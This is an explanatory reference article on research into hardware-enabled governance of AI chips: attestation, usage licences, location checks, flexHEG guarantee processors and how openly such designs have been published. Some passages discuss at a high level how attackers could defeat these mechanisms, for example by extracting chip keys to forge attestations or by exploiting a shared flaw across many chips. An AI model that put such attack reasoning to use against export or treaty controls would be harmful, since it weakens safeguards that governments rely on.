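# What hardware-enabled AI governance research has published and withheld

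## What a hardware governance project can publish or withhold

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in or attached to an AI chip that report on, prove or limit how people use the chip. These chips are the powerful processors that fill AI data centres, and most are Nvidia designs. Policy researchers became interested in them because training an advanced AI model takes thousands of chips, very few companies can make them, and chips can't be copied over the internet as datasets and algorithms can. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would leave almost all other computing unaffected. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari observed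 in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that those controls depend on knowing where a chip ends up after its sale but provide no way to find out.

Four kinds of mechanism recur in this research. In a location check, the chip answers signed challenges from servers at known places, and the delay of each answer gives an estimate of the chip's distance from that server. A usage licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops until its operator gets a new key. Workload verification lets a developer prove a property of a computation, such as how many operations a training run took, without handing over the model or the data. In attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, which a remote party can check.

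The other mechanisms often depend on attestation, which lets a remote party check what firmware (the low-level code that runs on a device's own processors) a device is running. The device holds a private key in protected memory, and outsiders hold the matching public key. When the device starts, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of its firmware, signs it with the private key, and sends it to the remote party. The remote party checks the signature and compares the hash with the value the manufacturer has published for that version. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) divides the result into a proof that the hardware is genuine and a proof that it holds a particular piece of software. Neither proof shows what the software does. If the code is closed, the remote party learns only that the chip runs software the manufacturer approved, and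 has to trust the manufacturer about what that software does. Nvidia already sells chips that attest, with some parts of the system public and others proprietary.

How much a hardware governance project discloses affects whether its mechanism can work at all. The manufacturer's word may be enough for an ordinary customer, but these mechanisms are meant for more demanding users, including rival governments that want to check each other's compliance with a treaty. O'Gara and colleagues also expect people to be sceptical of anything that looks similar to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. That chip had a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls, and objections over privacy and weak security kept it from wide adoption.

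### Five levels of disclosure

A project can make public any of the following.

| Level | What becomes public | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy case | Why the mechanism would help, whom it would affect and what it would cost | Argue for or against it |
| 2. Architecture | The main components and how they work together | Look for flaws in the concept |
| 3. Specification | Formats, algorithms, interfaces and limits, in enough detail to build from | Build a compatible version |
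| 4. Source | Source code or chip design files | Check the design itself and, if the licence permits, reuse it |
| 5. Physical build and tests | Materials, sensor layout, response times and the results of attempts to break in | Judge how well the device resists tampering, or plan an attack on it |

The policy case for a usage licence, for example, is that a stolen or smuggled chip loses much of its value once its licence runs out. The architecture consists of a meter that counts work, a licence that sets the allowance and a throttle that cuts performance when the allowance is gone. O'Gara and colleagues go slightly further, describing a scheme in which the licence provider signs every licence so that operators cannot forge one. Each licence carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used, which stops people from reusing an old licence. Each licence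 also carries the identity number of one chip, which stops people from using it on another.

An engineer could not build the mechanism from this description. She would also need the specification, which would set out the length of each field, the signature algorithm, the type of memory that stores the last serial number, and what happens if the power fails while the chip is updating that number. The source would be the meter's firmware and circuit description. The physical build would cover how the designers shielded the memory that holds the provider's public key and how long a laboratory took to get past the shield.

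Projects don't always move through the levels in order. A group can release working code for a prototype without writing a full specification, or publish tests of a casing and withhold the firmware. The public record is also an unreliable guide to what exists. Ansari rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms, from deployable to speculative, by the most advanced state that anyone had publicly documented. This method is reasonable, but it would not count a working prototype that a company had not disclosed.

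### Open source, auditable and merely published

A project publishes a design when it lets anyone read a description of it. The description alone doesn't give readers any files to inspect, and it may come without permission to reuse anything.

Making a project open source requires more than publishing its files. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) says that open source "doesn't just mean access to the source code" and requires terms that let anyone redistribute the software without paying a royalty. For hardware, the *Definition* from the Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA) requires that anyone can study, modify, distribute, make and sell the design, and that the files come in the format best suited to modifying it. The Turing Way, a research handbook, explains in *Open Source Hardware* that the files people use to build a device are derived from the editable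 originals and are often unsuitable for modification. A project that posts only the build files therefore lets others copy its device but gives them little chance to improve it.

A design is auditable if chosen or independent parties can inspect it, whether or not the public can. A company might show everything to a testing laboratory under a confidentiality agreement and show its customers nothing. European security certification allows for this. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts design information into three classes in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance that was not yet binding when it was published. Public information is available to anyone or to any customer. The maker gives out restricted information on request and records who received it. Sensitive information, such as the internal design, stays under the maker's control.

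Kohlbrenner, Shinde and colleagues (2020) argue in *Building Open Trusted Execution Environments* that the core of these environments, which are protected areas of a processor where code runs out of reach of the machine's operator, must be open source. Otherwise, they say, nobody can evaluate it independently and users depend even more on the developer. Taken literally, this goes too far, since an independent laboratory could audit a closed design under a confidentiality agreement. But it matters who picks the laboratory. Two governments that distrust each other would have little confidence in an auditor hired by the manufacturer, and each would want either its own inspectors or a public design.

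Open files do not make a device auditable either. Bellemare points out that a buyer still has to check that the chip matches the published design, since a factory could have altered the circuit. One way is to photograph the chip's layers under an electron microscope and compare them with the files. This can destroy the chip, in which case inspectors have to image a random sample and infer that the other chips are sound. X-ray methods that would leave the chip intact were still at an early stage.

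Some claims of openness concern devices that do not exist yet. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) wrote that flexHEG, their proposed add-on for checking rules on AI chips, "would be open source and auditable", which is a design goal. A paper that calls a design open source but releases no code belongs at the architecture level, or at the specification level if it is detailed enough.

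### Kerckhoffs's principle and the problem of physical protection

The classic argument against secret designs comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. One was that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

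The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 2001, shows how this works. According to *AES Development*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for candidates in 1997, announced fifteen the following year, and invited cryptographers everywhere to look for weaknesses over two rounds before it chose the winner. Anyone can read every step AES uses to scramble a message, but an eavesdropper still lacks the key. Keys are at least 128 bits long, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys of that length, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it without changing the cipher. Petitcolas makes the general point that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

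Security by obscurity is the opposite practice, in which protection depends partly on the attacker not knowing the design. Strictly, Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what designers should assume, not whether they should publish. An engineer can assume that attackers know the design and still keep it secret. Publishing it requires a further argument, usually that outsiders will find flaws the designers missed.

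Physical tamper protection fits Kerckhoffs's principle less well. Bellemare notes that Kerckhoffs assumed the user would keep the key somewhere secret. In a governed AI chip, the key is inside the chip, and the chip's owner may be the attacker. Someone who extracts the key can forge attestations, or load it onto a second machine in another country and pass a location check from there. The key therefore needs a physical barrier, typically a mesh of fine conductors with sensors that monitor its electrical properties and a circuit that erases the keys if anything changes. An attacker who knows the mesh spacing and how large a change triggers the circuit has a better idea of where to drill. The maker cannot replace the mesh in a hundred thousand installed chips the way it could replace a leaked key.

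It is also hard to say how strong tamper protection is. Staat and colleagues (2021) accept in *Anti-Tamper Radio* that it falls short of the security people expect of modern cryptography. Its strength depends on the attacker's tools, which improve over time. O'Gara and colleagues mention that electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper.

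Manufacturers tend to disclose little about their tamper protections. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. They found little public information about how any of the four resists tampering. They attribute this to a common practice of obscurity in hardware security, where attackers have more of an advantage than they do in cryptography. Staat and colleagues had the same problem with a module that Amazon uses to guard its cloud customers' keys. Its documentation describes little beyond a hard metal case, a removable cover and an internal switch that wipes the secrets.

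Certification rewards makers for withholding design details. Under ENISA's guidance, evaluators add up points for the time, skill, equipment and knowledge that an attack takes, and a higher total means a more resistant device. Needing only public knowledge adds no points. If working out the attack takes sensitive design information, evaluators add three points, as many as for an attack that takes between a week and a month to work out. They must explain why time and expertise could not have replaced that information. Even so, a maker who publishes the internal design may lose those points.

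Standaert (2022), in *Improving the Design and Evaluation of Cryptographic Implementations against Leakage*, wants certifiers to stop giving credit for keeping a design secret, because nobody can define that secrecy well enough to measure it. He is a cryptographer at UCLouvain in Belgium who studies side-channel attacks, which recover a key from a chip's power use, timing or radio emissions. In his account, these attacks surprised the industry, which lacked a proper remedy and so combined partial countermeasures with some obscurity. Two decades of research have since made the obscurity unnecessary. The EU's research information service, CORDIS, reports that a project on "security without obscurity" built open prototypes, including a chip, and confirmed that the approach is feasible in general.

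This is good evidence for circuits, because engineers can measure how much a chip leaks and how much noise covers the leak, then calculate what an attacker who knows the whole design could learn. The equivalent calculation for a wire mesh or a block of resin is less clear.

Some designs reduce how much must stay secret. *Threshold-based Obfuscated Keys with Quantifiable Security against Invasive Readout* (2017) describes a circuit that hides a key in the voltages at which certain transistors switch, and allows for an attacker who knows everything else. O'Gara and colleagues describe casings that generate a key from their own random manufacturing variations, so that drilling through the casing destroys the key. A maker could publish the whole design of such a casing, because the only secret is the key, which nobody chose or wrote down. These schemes can also fail. Bellemare cites researchers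 who used an electron microscope to reconstruct a key of this general type in a chip.

Ansari suggests that a treaty needs only devices that reliably show tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than devices that nobody can tamper with. Inspectors can recognise a tampered device only if they know what an intact one looks like, so the other side's inspectors would need at least some of the physical details that manufacturers now withhold.

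### Four signs that openness was deliberate

Researchers publish for many reasons that have nothing to do with strategy. Academics need papers, and think tanks write reports so that officials will read them. A public design is therefore weak evidence that anyone weighed openness against secrecy. To tell a choice from a habit, this reference applies a test of its own, which looks for four signs:

- *A reason stated in advance.* The project behind the open prototypes is a clear case. Its description, UCLouvain's *Security Without Obscurity for Reliable Devices*, says that letting adversaries know implementation details should improve the understanding of physical security. A reason that appears only after the release counts for less, because anyone can supply one later.
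- *A rule about what to withhold.* People who have thought about openness usually know where it should stop. They might publish the circuit and hold back the sensor settings, or delay the details of a flaw until owners have had time to fix it.
- *A requirement from a funder or partner.* NIST's call in 1997 specified a publicly disclosed algorithm, so nobody could enter the AES contest with a secret cipher.
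- *A cost knowingly accepted.* The same call required that the winning algorithm be free of royalties worldwide, and the entrants knew this when they submitted their work. For a chip maker the cost might be certification points, or a head start for attackers.

The four signs are not equally strong evidence of a deliberate choice. Evidence that a project gave something up is the hardest to fake. A funder's requirement shows that somebody made a choice, but perhaps not the researchers, and if the funder puts the same clause in every grant, it shows no judgement about AI chips in particular. If all four signs are absent, habit is the more likely explanation, but their absence does not prove it, since a group can debate the question at length without writing any of it down.

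## The first policy reports, 2023 to mid-2024

Four publications between March 2023 and February 2024 introduced many of the mechanisms that later projects tried to design in detail. All four explain why a government might want AI chips to report on or limit their own use and outline how that could work, but none contains a design that an engineer could build from.

The earliest report was *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) by Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard. Shavit asked how governments could check that nobody was training a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind had trained in 2022.) The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had the more immediate aim of making US export controls easier to enforce. It published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist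 and Withers, on 8 January 2024 with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank.

Ten days later, RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. According to its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper introduces the concept of hardware-enabled governance mechanisms and discusses two that could limit how people use American-designed chips. RAND also published the proceedings of an expert workshop on the subject. In February, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a much broader set of measures, including hardware mechanisms, reporting rules for cloud providers and an international chip registry.

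Neither Shavit's acknowledgements nor CNAS's web summary of its report names a funder. Five of the Sastry paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which would be subject to such rules. The paper says that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, and that the authors differed widely on which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

The field was small. Lennart Heim worked on both the RAND paper and the Sastry paper. Kulp later co-wrote the O'Gara report, and Onni Aarne went on to write about flexHEG with Petrie. Agreement among these publications is therefore only weak evidence that the ideas are sound.

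| Publication | Main hardware mechanisms | Highest level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Snapshots of a model's weights, checked by inspectors | 2. Architecture |
| CNAS | A security module that requires current firmware and, where applicable, a licence | 2. Architecture |
| Kulp and colleagues | Offline licences and fixed sets of chips | 2. Architecture |
| Sastry and colleagues | Workload monitoring, networking limits, remote enforcement and multiparty control | 1. Policy case, with some architecture |

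### Snapshots, training records and inspections

Shavit's scheme is a form of workload verification. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would collect snapshots from some of the chips and ask the developer to account for them.

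Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. Suppose a forbidden training run used a fraction *f* of all registered chips and left a snapshot on each. If inspectors pick *n* chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is about (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a run that used 1% of the chips, 300 inspections reduce that chance to about 5%. The calculation fails if the developer has unregistered chips, because those chips cannot be in the sample. Shavit therefore added a third part to the scheme, monitoring the supply chain so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips. The scheme would exclude consumer devices.

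The difficult step is checking the developer's account. A dishonest developer could train a model on forbidden data and then write a false record that seems to lead to the same weights. Computer scientists had already studied a related problem called proof of learning, in which someone shows that they trained a model by saving intermediate versions, so that a checker can repeat parts of the training and compare the results. Shavit needed a new variant because here the person supplying the proof may be the one hiding something. Two honest runs of the same training step can also differ slightly because of rounding, so a checker has to accept a close match, which leaves a dishonest developer some room to cheat. And unless the training is repeated on machines that both sides trust, the developer has to hand over the model and data that the scheme was supposed to keep confidential.

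Shavit called the paper a "high-level solution design" and left several of these problems open. The paper reaches only the architecture level on the scale of disclosure, because it does not give the snapshot format or the code for taking snapshots. That was still enough detail for a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a new model for compute center verification*, to summarise the framework, call it promising and offer an alternative. The post stressed that safe and unsafe training can use nearly identical infrastructure, which is why an inspector can't judge a data centre by its equipment.

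### Licences and limits on networking

Snapshots help inspectors discover a violation after it has happened. The main mechanism proposed in the CNAS report, a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, could stop a chip from working. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator.

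The firmware could enforce limits on what people used the chip for. It could also produce attestations that let a user prove how much computation a training run had taken or which dataset it had used. CNAS presented this as a way to avoid secret monitoring and back doors.

Requiring current firmware improves security because when someone finds a flaw, users have to install the repair or lose the use of their chips. CNAS also wanted governments to be able to implement new export rules through a software update. That gives whoever signs the firmware considerable power to change what a chip allows after a customer has bought it, so a foreign buyer would have good reason to want to read the code. In its summary, CNAS promises users privacy but does not discuss whether they or anyone else should be able to inspect the firmware.

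Kulp and colleagues also proposed offline licences, which do not require a chip to stay connected to a licensing server. The chip's operator can obtain the licence separately and load it, much as in the scheme of serial numbers and chip identities that O'Gara and colleagues later described. The other RAND mechanism, the fixed set, limits which chips can work together. The manufacturer sells chips in a group whose members can exchange data with one another at full speed but have only slow connections, or none, to chips outside it. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a later policy proposal, would use licences to enforce restrictions on who uses a chip or where, and fixed sets to prevent unauthorised training of models with both military and civilian uses.

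Fixed sets could do this because training splits a model's work across many chips that must keep exchanging results. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. A connection of 400 gigabits per second carries that in four seconds, but a connection of one gigabit per second needs about 27 minutes, and training a large model takes a great many exchanges. A finished model can often run within one small group of chips, so the limit would hurt ordinary users less. The limit becomes less effective as researchers find training methods that exchange results less often.

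Sastry and colleagues list the same idea as a "compute cap" that works through physical limits on networking between chips. They add remote enforcement through hardware, privacy-preserving workload monitoring, and multiparty control, in which a risky training run could go ahead only if several parties agreed. The paper mainly makes the policy case. It discusses what each mechanism would let a government do and how it could go wrong, with less technical detail than CNAS or RAND provide.

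### Where the facts about chips came from

Much of the case for these mechanisms depends on what existing chips can do. CNAS wrote that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the necessary features, and gave examples from products in use. iPhones block unauthorised applications, Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised, and many online games use a security device in the player's computer to catch cheats. CNAS concluded that closing the remaining gaps in AI chips would probably take only moderate development work, except for protection against physical tampering. Leading firms might finish this work in as little as 18 months, or take up to four years.

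These examples are public knowledge. The endnotes to CNAS's summary cite government notices, news reports, academic papers and other think-tank work, but no interviews or technical manuals from chip makers. The summary also doesn't break down the 18-month estimate. That estimate concerns the part of the work that outsiders know least about, so someone who had not worked inside one of these companies would find it hard to judge whether it was realistic.

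Shavit also relied on public sources, and Sastry and colleagues drew heavily on published research. Readers can therefore look up the evidence, but these papers could reveal little about commercial chips beyond what the manufacturers had already made public.

The policy process sometimes explains a document's form. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department revised its chip export controls and asked for comments, and CNAS took part of that request as a sign of interest in on-chip governance. The subtitle of RAND's working paper refers to technical solutions that could exempt chips and computers from two categories in those controls. A paper meant to influence a rule has to be available to the officials and companies who will argue about the rule. RAND also uses working papers to share early results and invite comments, so the format is little evidence of whether anyone had considered keeping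 the work private.

### Weaknesses, and what the authors said about secrecy

The early reports discussed the weak points of their proposals fairly openly. Shavit acknowledged that someone with physical access to a chip could attack it. According to its abstract, the RAND paper analyses threats to its mechanisms, how an attacker might compromise them and which protections could help. Sastry and colleagues focused on policy risks, including threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and excessive concentration of power. They also pointed out that better algorithms could reduce the computing a dangerous model needs, and that some narrow but dangerous models already need little.

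CNAS said existing products were not good enough, because commercial security features do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. Its report distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, which require different levels of protection. If inspectors can visit occasionally, a chip that reliably shows tampering may be enough, because it deters an owner who wants to avoid being caught. An openly hostile owner who refuses inspections will not be deterred, so the chip itself has to resist the attack. CNAS recommended starting with the easier settings and strengthening the hardware in later generations.

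It also recommended that outsiders attack the mechanisms before anyone relied on them. The US cybersecurity agency would set up programmes to find flaws, and a public prize would reward people who found vulnerabilities in the security features of chips already on sale. This kind of open testing does not require open design, because a researcher can break a chip and win the prize without seeing the manufacturer's files.

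Shavit came closest to discussing what should stay secret. The paper touches on secret heuristics, which are undisclosed rules of thumb that inspectors could use to spot a false training record. This is a small case of security by obscurity, since a developer who knows exactly which signs inspectors look for can produce a record that lacks them. Shavit also mentions open-source roots of trust. A root of trust is the hardware, keys and first code that every later security check on a device relies on. The two remarks are compatible, since the chip's foundations could be public while inspectors kept some of their methods secret. But both concern how a future system would operate, and Shavit did not present them as a policy on what the paper itself would include.

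The others offer even less on this point. CNAS's summary and RAND's abstract don't mention leaving material out. Sastry and colleagues warn about leaks of sensitive information, but they mean information about the companies and countries subject to the rules. By the test of four signs, this is little evidence of a deliberate decision either to publish or to withhold material.

### The comparison with digital rights management

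The most detailed outside criticism from this period came from Chris Rohlf, a security researcher whom RAND had consulted for a separate report on protecting AI models from theft. In a blog post on 7 April 2024, Rohlf (2024) described the CNAS and RAND proposals as "conceptually very similar" to digital rights management, the technology that film, music and game companies use to limit how customers use what they buy. In both cases, the seller builds restrictions into a device and then gives it to the person they are meant to restrict. Programmers broke the copy protection on DVDs in 1999 after extracting a key from playback software.

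Rohlf found problems with each of the main ways to build such a lock. Circuits on the AI chip itself are harder to attack physically, but they take up space that could hold more processing cores. A separate processor on the circuit board could have tamper seals and wipe its own memory, though a government with a large supply of chips to experiment on could probably still get past it. Firmware is cheaper and more flexible, and Nvidia's confidential computing system might provide a base for it. But such protected environments have had many flaws, often because programmers write them in C, a language that makes memory errors easy.

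Rohlf did not think that keeping the firmware secret would help much. A hostile government could probably extract it from a chip and work out how it operates, and might also try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. "No amount of obfuscation of this binary code will provide a security guarantee," he wrote. This is close to Kerckhoffs's assumption that the enemy already has the design. If Rohlf is right, manufacturers would lose less protection by publishing the code than they might think, though he did not argue that they should publish it.

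Rohlf's most useful point is about how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If it costs *F* to find a way past the mechanism and *c* to apply it to each chip, unlocking *n* chips costs *F* + *nc*. When every chip has the same software flaw, *c* is close to zero. With invented figures, an attacker who spends $10 million to find the flaw and then unlocks 100,000 chips pays $100 for each, a tiny fraction of the price of an AI chip. If instead each chip has its own key, and extracting it takes $10,000 of laboratory work, unlocking the same number of chips costs another $1 billion. Rohlf therefore wanted designs in which the attacker's cost rises at least in proportion to the number of chips. A unique key in every chip would help, but only if no shared flaw lets an attacker bypass it.

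CNAS had anticipated part of this criticism. Its report's section on the track record of similar technology cites the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a protected processor that has resisted attacks fairly well. Rohlf replied that breaking into a phone is worth much less than defeating an export control, so attackers would put far more money and effort into AI chips. That seems right, but his conclusion that the mechanism would have to be "near perfect" to have long-term value fits an openly hostile owner better than one who has agreed to inspections. A mechanism that makes smuggled chips expensive to unlock could also be useful without being perfect.

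Rohlf also objected that buyers could avoid the mechanism by using any powerful chip that lacks it, and he pointed to China's investment in its own semiconductor industry. CNAS had relied on the fact that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. Both observations can be true, and the mechanism would lose value as alternatives improve. Rohlf also doubted the starting assumption that larger models are more dangerous, which is an AI policy dispute that chip design can't resolve.

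Less technical criticism came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington. Its piece *Trusted Chips* has a full title that includes the warning that the discussion of trusted chips "risks distracting from solving policy issues". *Trusted Chips* describes governable AI chips as an extension of earlier proposals for trusted microcontrollers, the small processors that control ordinary devices. It also criticizes broader versions of the idea, such as the "trusted, secure and green chips" in Europe's 2023 Chips Act, for still lacking a clear definition.

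CNAS returned to the subject in December 2024 with a partial answer to the critics, and discussed the precedent of the Clipper chip and its government back door. It called for direct public funding of research into hardware security, and suggested that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise not to apply new export restrictions to chips that had them. These measures would reward companies for doing the engineering that Rohlf thought so difficult, but CNAS did not offer a design that answered his technical objections.

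### No code, chip designs or test results

None of the four publications came with source code, chip design files or tests of a working mechanism. Sastry and colleagues directed readers to a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but only for the paper's figures.

The closest thing to a test result was for software. In July 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud published *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, in which they proposed ways to detect a false training record and tested them against several kinds of cheating. CNAS cites the paper as a possible basis for checking which data a developer had used. The work addressed one of the open problems in Shavit's framework, but the experiments did not involve a chip that saved snapshots or resisted tampering.

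These gaps most likely exist because the authors had not built anything. CNAS expected AI chip makers to do most of the development, with academic and commercial laboratories perhaps working on tamper-proof enclosures. It wanted NIST to produce technical standards and reference implementations, which are working examples that other engineers can follow. Under that plan, other people would have produced the specification-level and source-level material later. The companies would have decided how much of their own work to release unless the government made disclosure a condition of its support, which CNAS's summary does not propose.

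The published work gave attackers little practical help, since there was no particular device to attack, but it had political consequences. Chinese state media later cited American writing of this kind as a reason to distrust Nvidia's chips. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, returned to licences and location checks and still described important questions about tamper protection as unresolved.

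## The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee reports, 2024 to 2025

The four early reports left the engineering to others. In August 2024 a small group of researchers began doing part of it in a series of documents about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A flexHEG device would sit beside an AI chip, check the chip's work against rules that can change over time, and prove compliance without revealing the work. The group described its device in more detail than the early reports had described theirs. It also made openness part of the design so that rival governments could rely on the device.

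### From a memo to three reports

The series began with a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). It set two conditions: nobody should be able to bypass the rule check, even through sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and the people who set the rules should be able to change them without changing the hardware. The memo rated the readiness of the necessary technologies between 2 and 6 on a nine-point scale, with 7 as the target. Its authors believed a well-organised effort could demonstrate prototypes by the end of 2025.

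The memo ended by telling funders to "feel free to reuse ideas and language used in this memo" in their own calls for proposals. It was not itself a funding call, but interested teams could send in a page or two about their plans. The invitation to reuse covered only the text, and the memo did not ask for the hardware to be open source.

That demand came in an interim report dated 23 August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, in which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) wrote that the design should be "fully open source" so that outside auditors could check it. Two of the four authors, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the British government. ARIA then commissioned three further reports, all dated April 2025. Ammann and Dalrymple also co-wrote Part I, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled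 Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which gives an overview. Part II, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering. The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), discusses how governments might come to trust and use the device. The latest versions of Parts I and II on the preprint server arXiv date from 18 June 2025.

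The plan became less ambitious over time. Dalrymple's original idea was a device that would enforce internationally agreed rules entirely by itself. It would have no software bugs and nobody would be able to tamper with it, so the memo raised the possibility of doing without chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. In an appendix to Part I, Petrie and colleagues concluded that important parts of this were probably infeasible, at least in early versions, because nobody could justify so much trust in a device that had not yet been widely used. Inspectors would have to visit data centres, and they would need a register of chips to know where to go. Petrie and colleagues kept the requirement that the design be transparent.

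### The device step by step

The design puts each AI chip, or a group of them, in a sealed casing with a much smaller processor. The interim report calls this the secure processor, and the 2025 reports call it the guarantee processor. It reads what goes into and out of the AI chip, checks it against the current rules and signs a statement of the result with a private key. If a treaty limited the number of operations a developer may use to train a model, the guarantee processors in the data centre would add up the operations and sign a statement that the total was below the limit, without revealing the exact figure, the model or the data. If the parties to the treaty want enforcement as well as evidence, the guarantee processor can also block work that breaks a rule.

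The casing, or secure enclosure, protects both processors. If its sensors detect an intrusion, it erases the secrets inside, including the signing key. It can also be set up to destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. In Part I, Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Without that separation, a foreign buyer would have good reason to see the device as a kill switch.

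Heat makes this enclosure harder to build than the casings around existing security modules. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. The interim report considers a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres, cooled through a copper enclosure two centimetres thick. The temperature difference across the copper is the heat flow per unit of area, multiplied by the thickness and divided by copper's conductivity, or about 42°C. With the outside at 20°C, the chip would reach 62°C.

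Repairs are also a problem, because a technician who opens a sealed enclosure looks much like an attacker. Petrie and Aarne mention that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. A large enclosure could hold spare chips and so need opening less often, but anyone who broke into it would reach more chips at once.

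A guarantee processor that monitors only part of a chip's activity could miss a violation. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component controlled by the guarantee processor and placed on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The interlock can monitor everything that passes, block it if necessary, and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure so that only approved devices can read it. The guarantee processors also control the exchange of encryption keys, which lets them identify which chips are working together.

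An interlock close to the chip would have to be very fast. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (Nvidia's fast connection between chips) and 128 gigabytes a second over the route to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with the network interface controller, which connects the chips to the data-centre network. Several companies make these controllers, and Amazon already uses its own as a security boundary. However, chips in the same rack can communicate over NVLink, which bypasses the controller.

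Part II also roughly estimates how much computing power encryption would use. Encrypting and authenticating data takes about 75 operations per byte, so all NVLink traffic would require 900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75, or about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, operations a second. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so this would use around 3% of its computing power. The figure is 11% for all memory traffic and 0.5% for traffic to the wider network. These are order-of-magnitude estimates and leave out any delay to each message. An earlier version cited Wikipedia and the AI model Claude for the number of operations per byte. In 2026 Ansari wrote that published research had not yet addressed the performance overhead of sending all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. That is slightly too strong, given the encryption estimate, but nobody had measured the total overhead.

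### Updates that need several signatures

Most devices accept new firmware if it carries the manufacturer's signature. A flexHEG device would instead require valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties. If *k* is 3 and *n* is 5, three governments can approve an update that the other two oppose, and any three can block one. In general, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 parties to block an update. A higher *k* protects better against unwanted rules but makes it easier for a few governments to delay an urgent security repair.

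Petrie and Aarne published short pseudocode for this check. The function takes the new firmware, a list of signatures, the public keys of the authorised signers and the number *k*. It hashes the firmware and goes through the signatures one at a time, skipping any from unauthorised signers or signers it has already counted. It checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key and approves the update as soon as it has *k* valid ones.

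A programmer could quickly turn the pseudocode into working code, but it is a small part of an update system. It relies on a signature-checking function that it does not define. It does not check the firmware's version number, although Petrie and Aarne want the finished processor to refuse old versions. It also does not cover the loss or theft of a government's key, which the group had listed as an open question in the interim report.

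Whether owners have to install updates depends on what the device is for. If it only provides evidence, updates can be optional, because each signed statement identifies the rules that were in force. If it enforces rules, it could stop working unless its owner regularly loads a new licence, perhaps every three months, that specifies the oldest acceptable firmware. Whoever issues the licences could then shut down chips by withholding new licences. Petrie and Aarne suggest a permanent fallback, a minimal set of rules under which a chip could always run at reduced performance. But if someone found a security flaw in the fallback, nobody could repair it without the owner's cooperation.

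### Openness as a design requirement

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a complete flexHEG system, and three of them are about trust. The device must have no back door for secret surveillance or control and no deliberate security flaws, and third parties must be able to verify that it works as expected. They give three methods for making back doors less likely, which a designer could combine. One is open source, which is not itself a requirement. Another is to run the checks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, because the configuration can be public and the regular structure may be easier to inspect. The last is to buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers, give them all the same instructions and compare the results.

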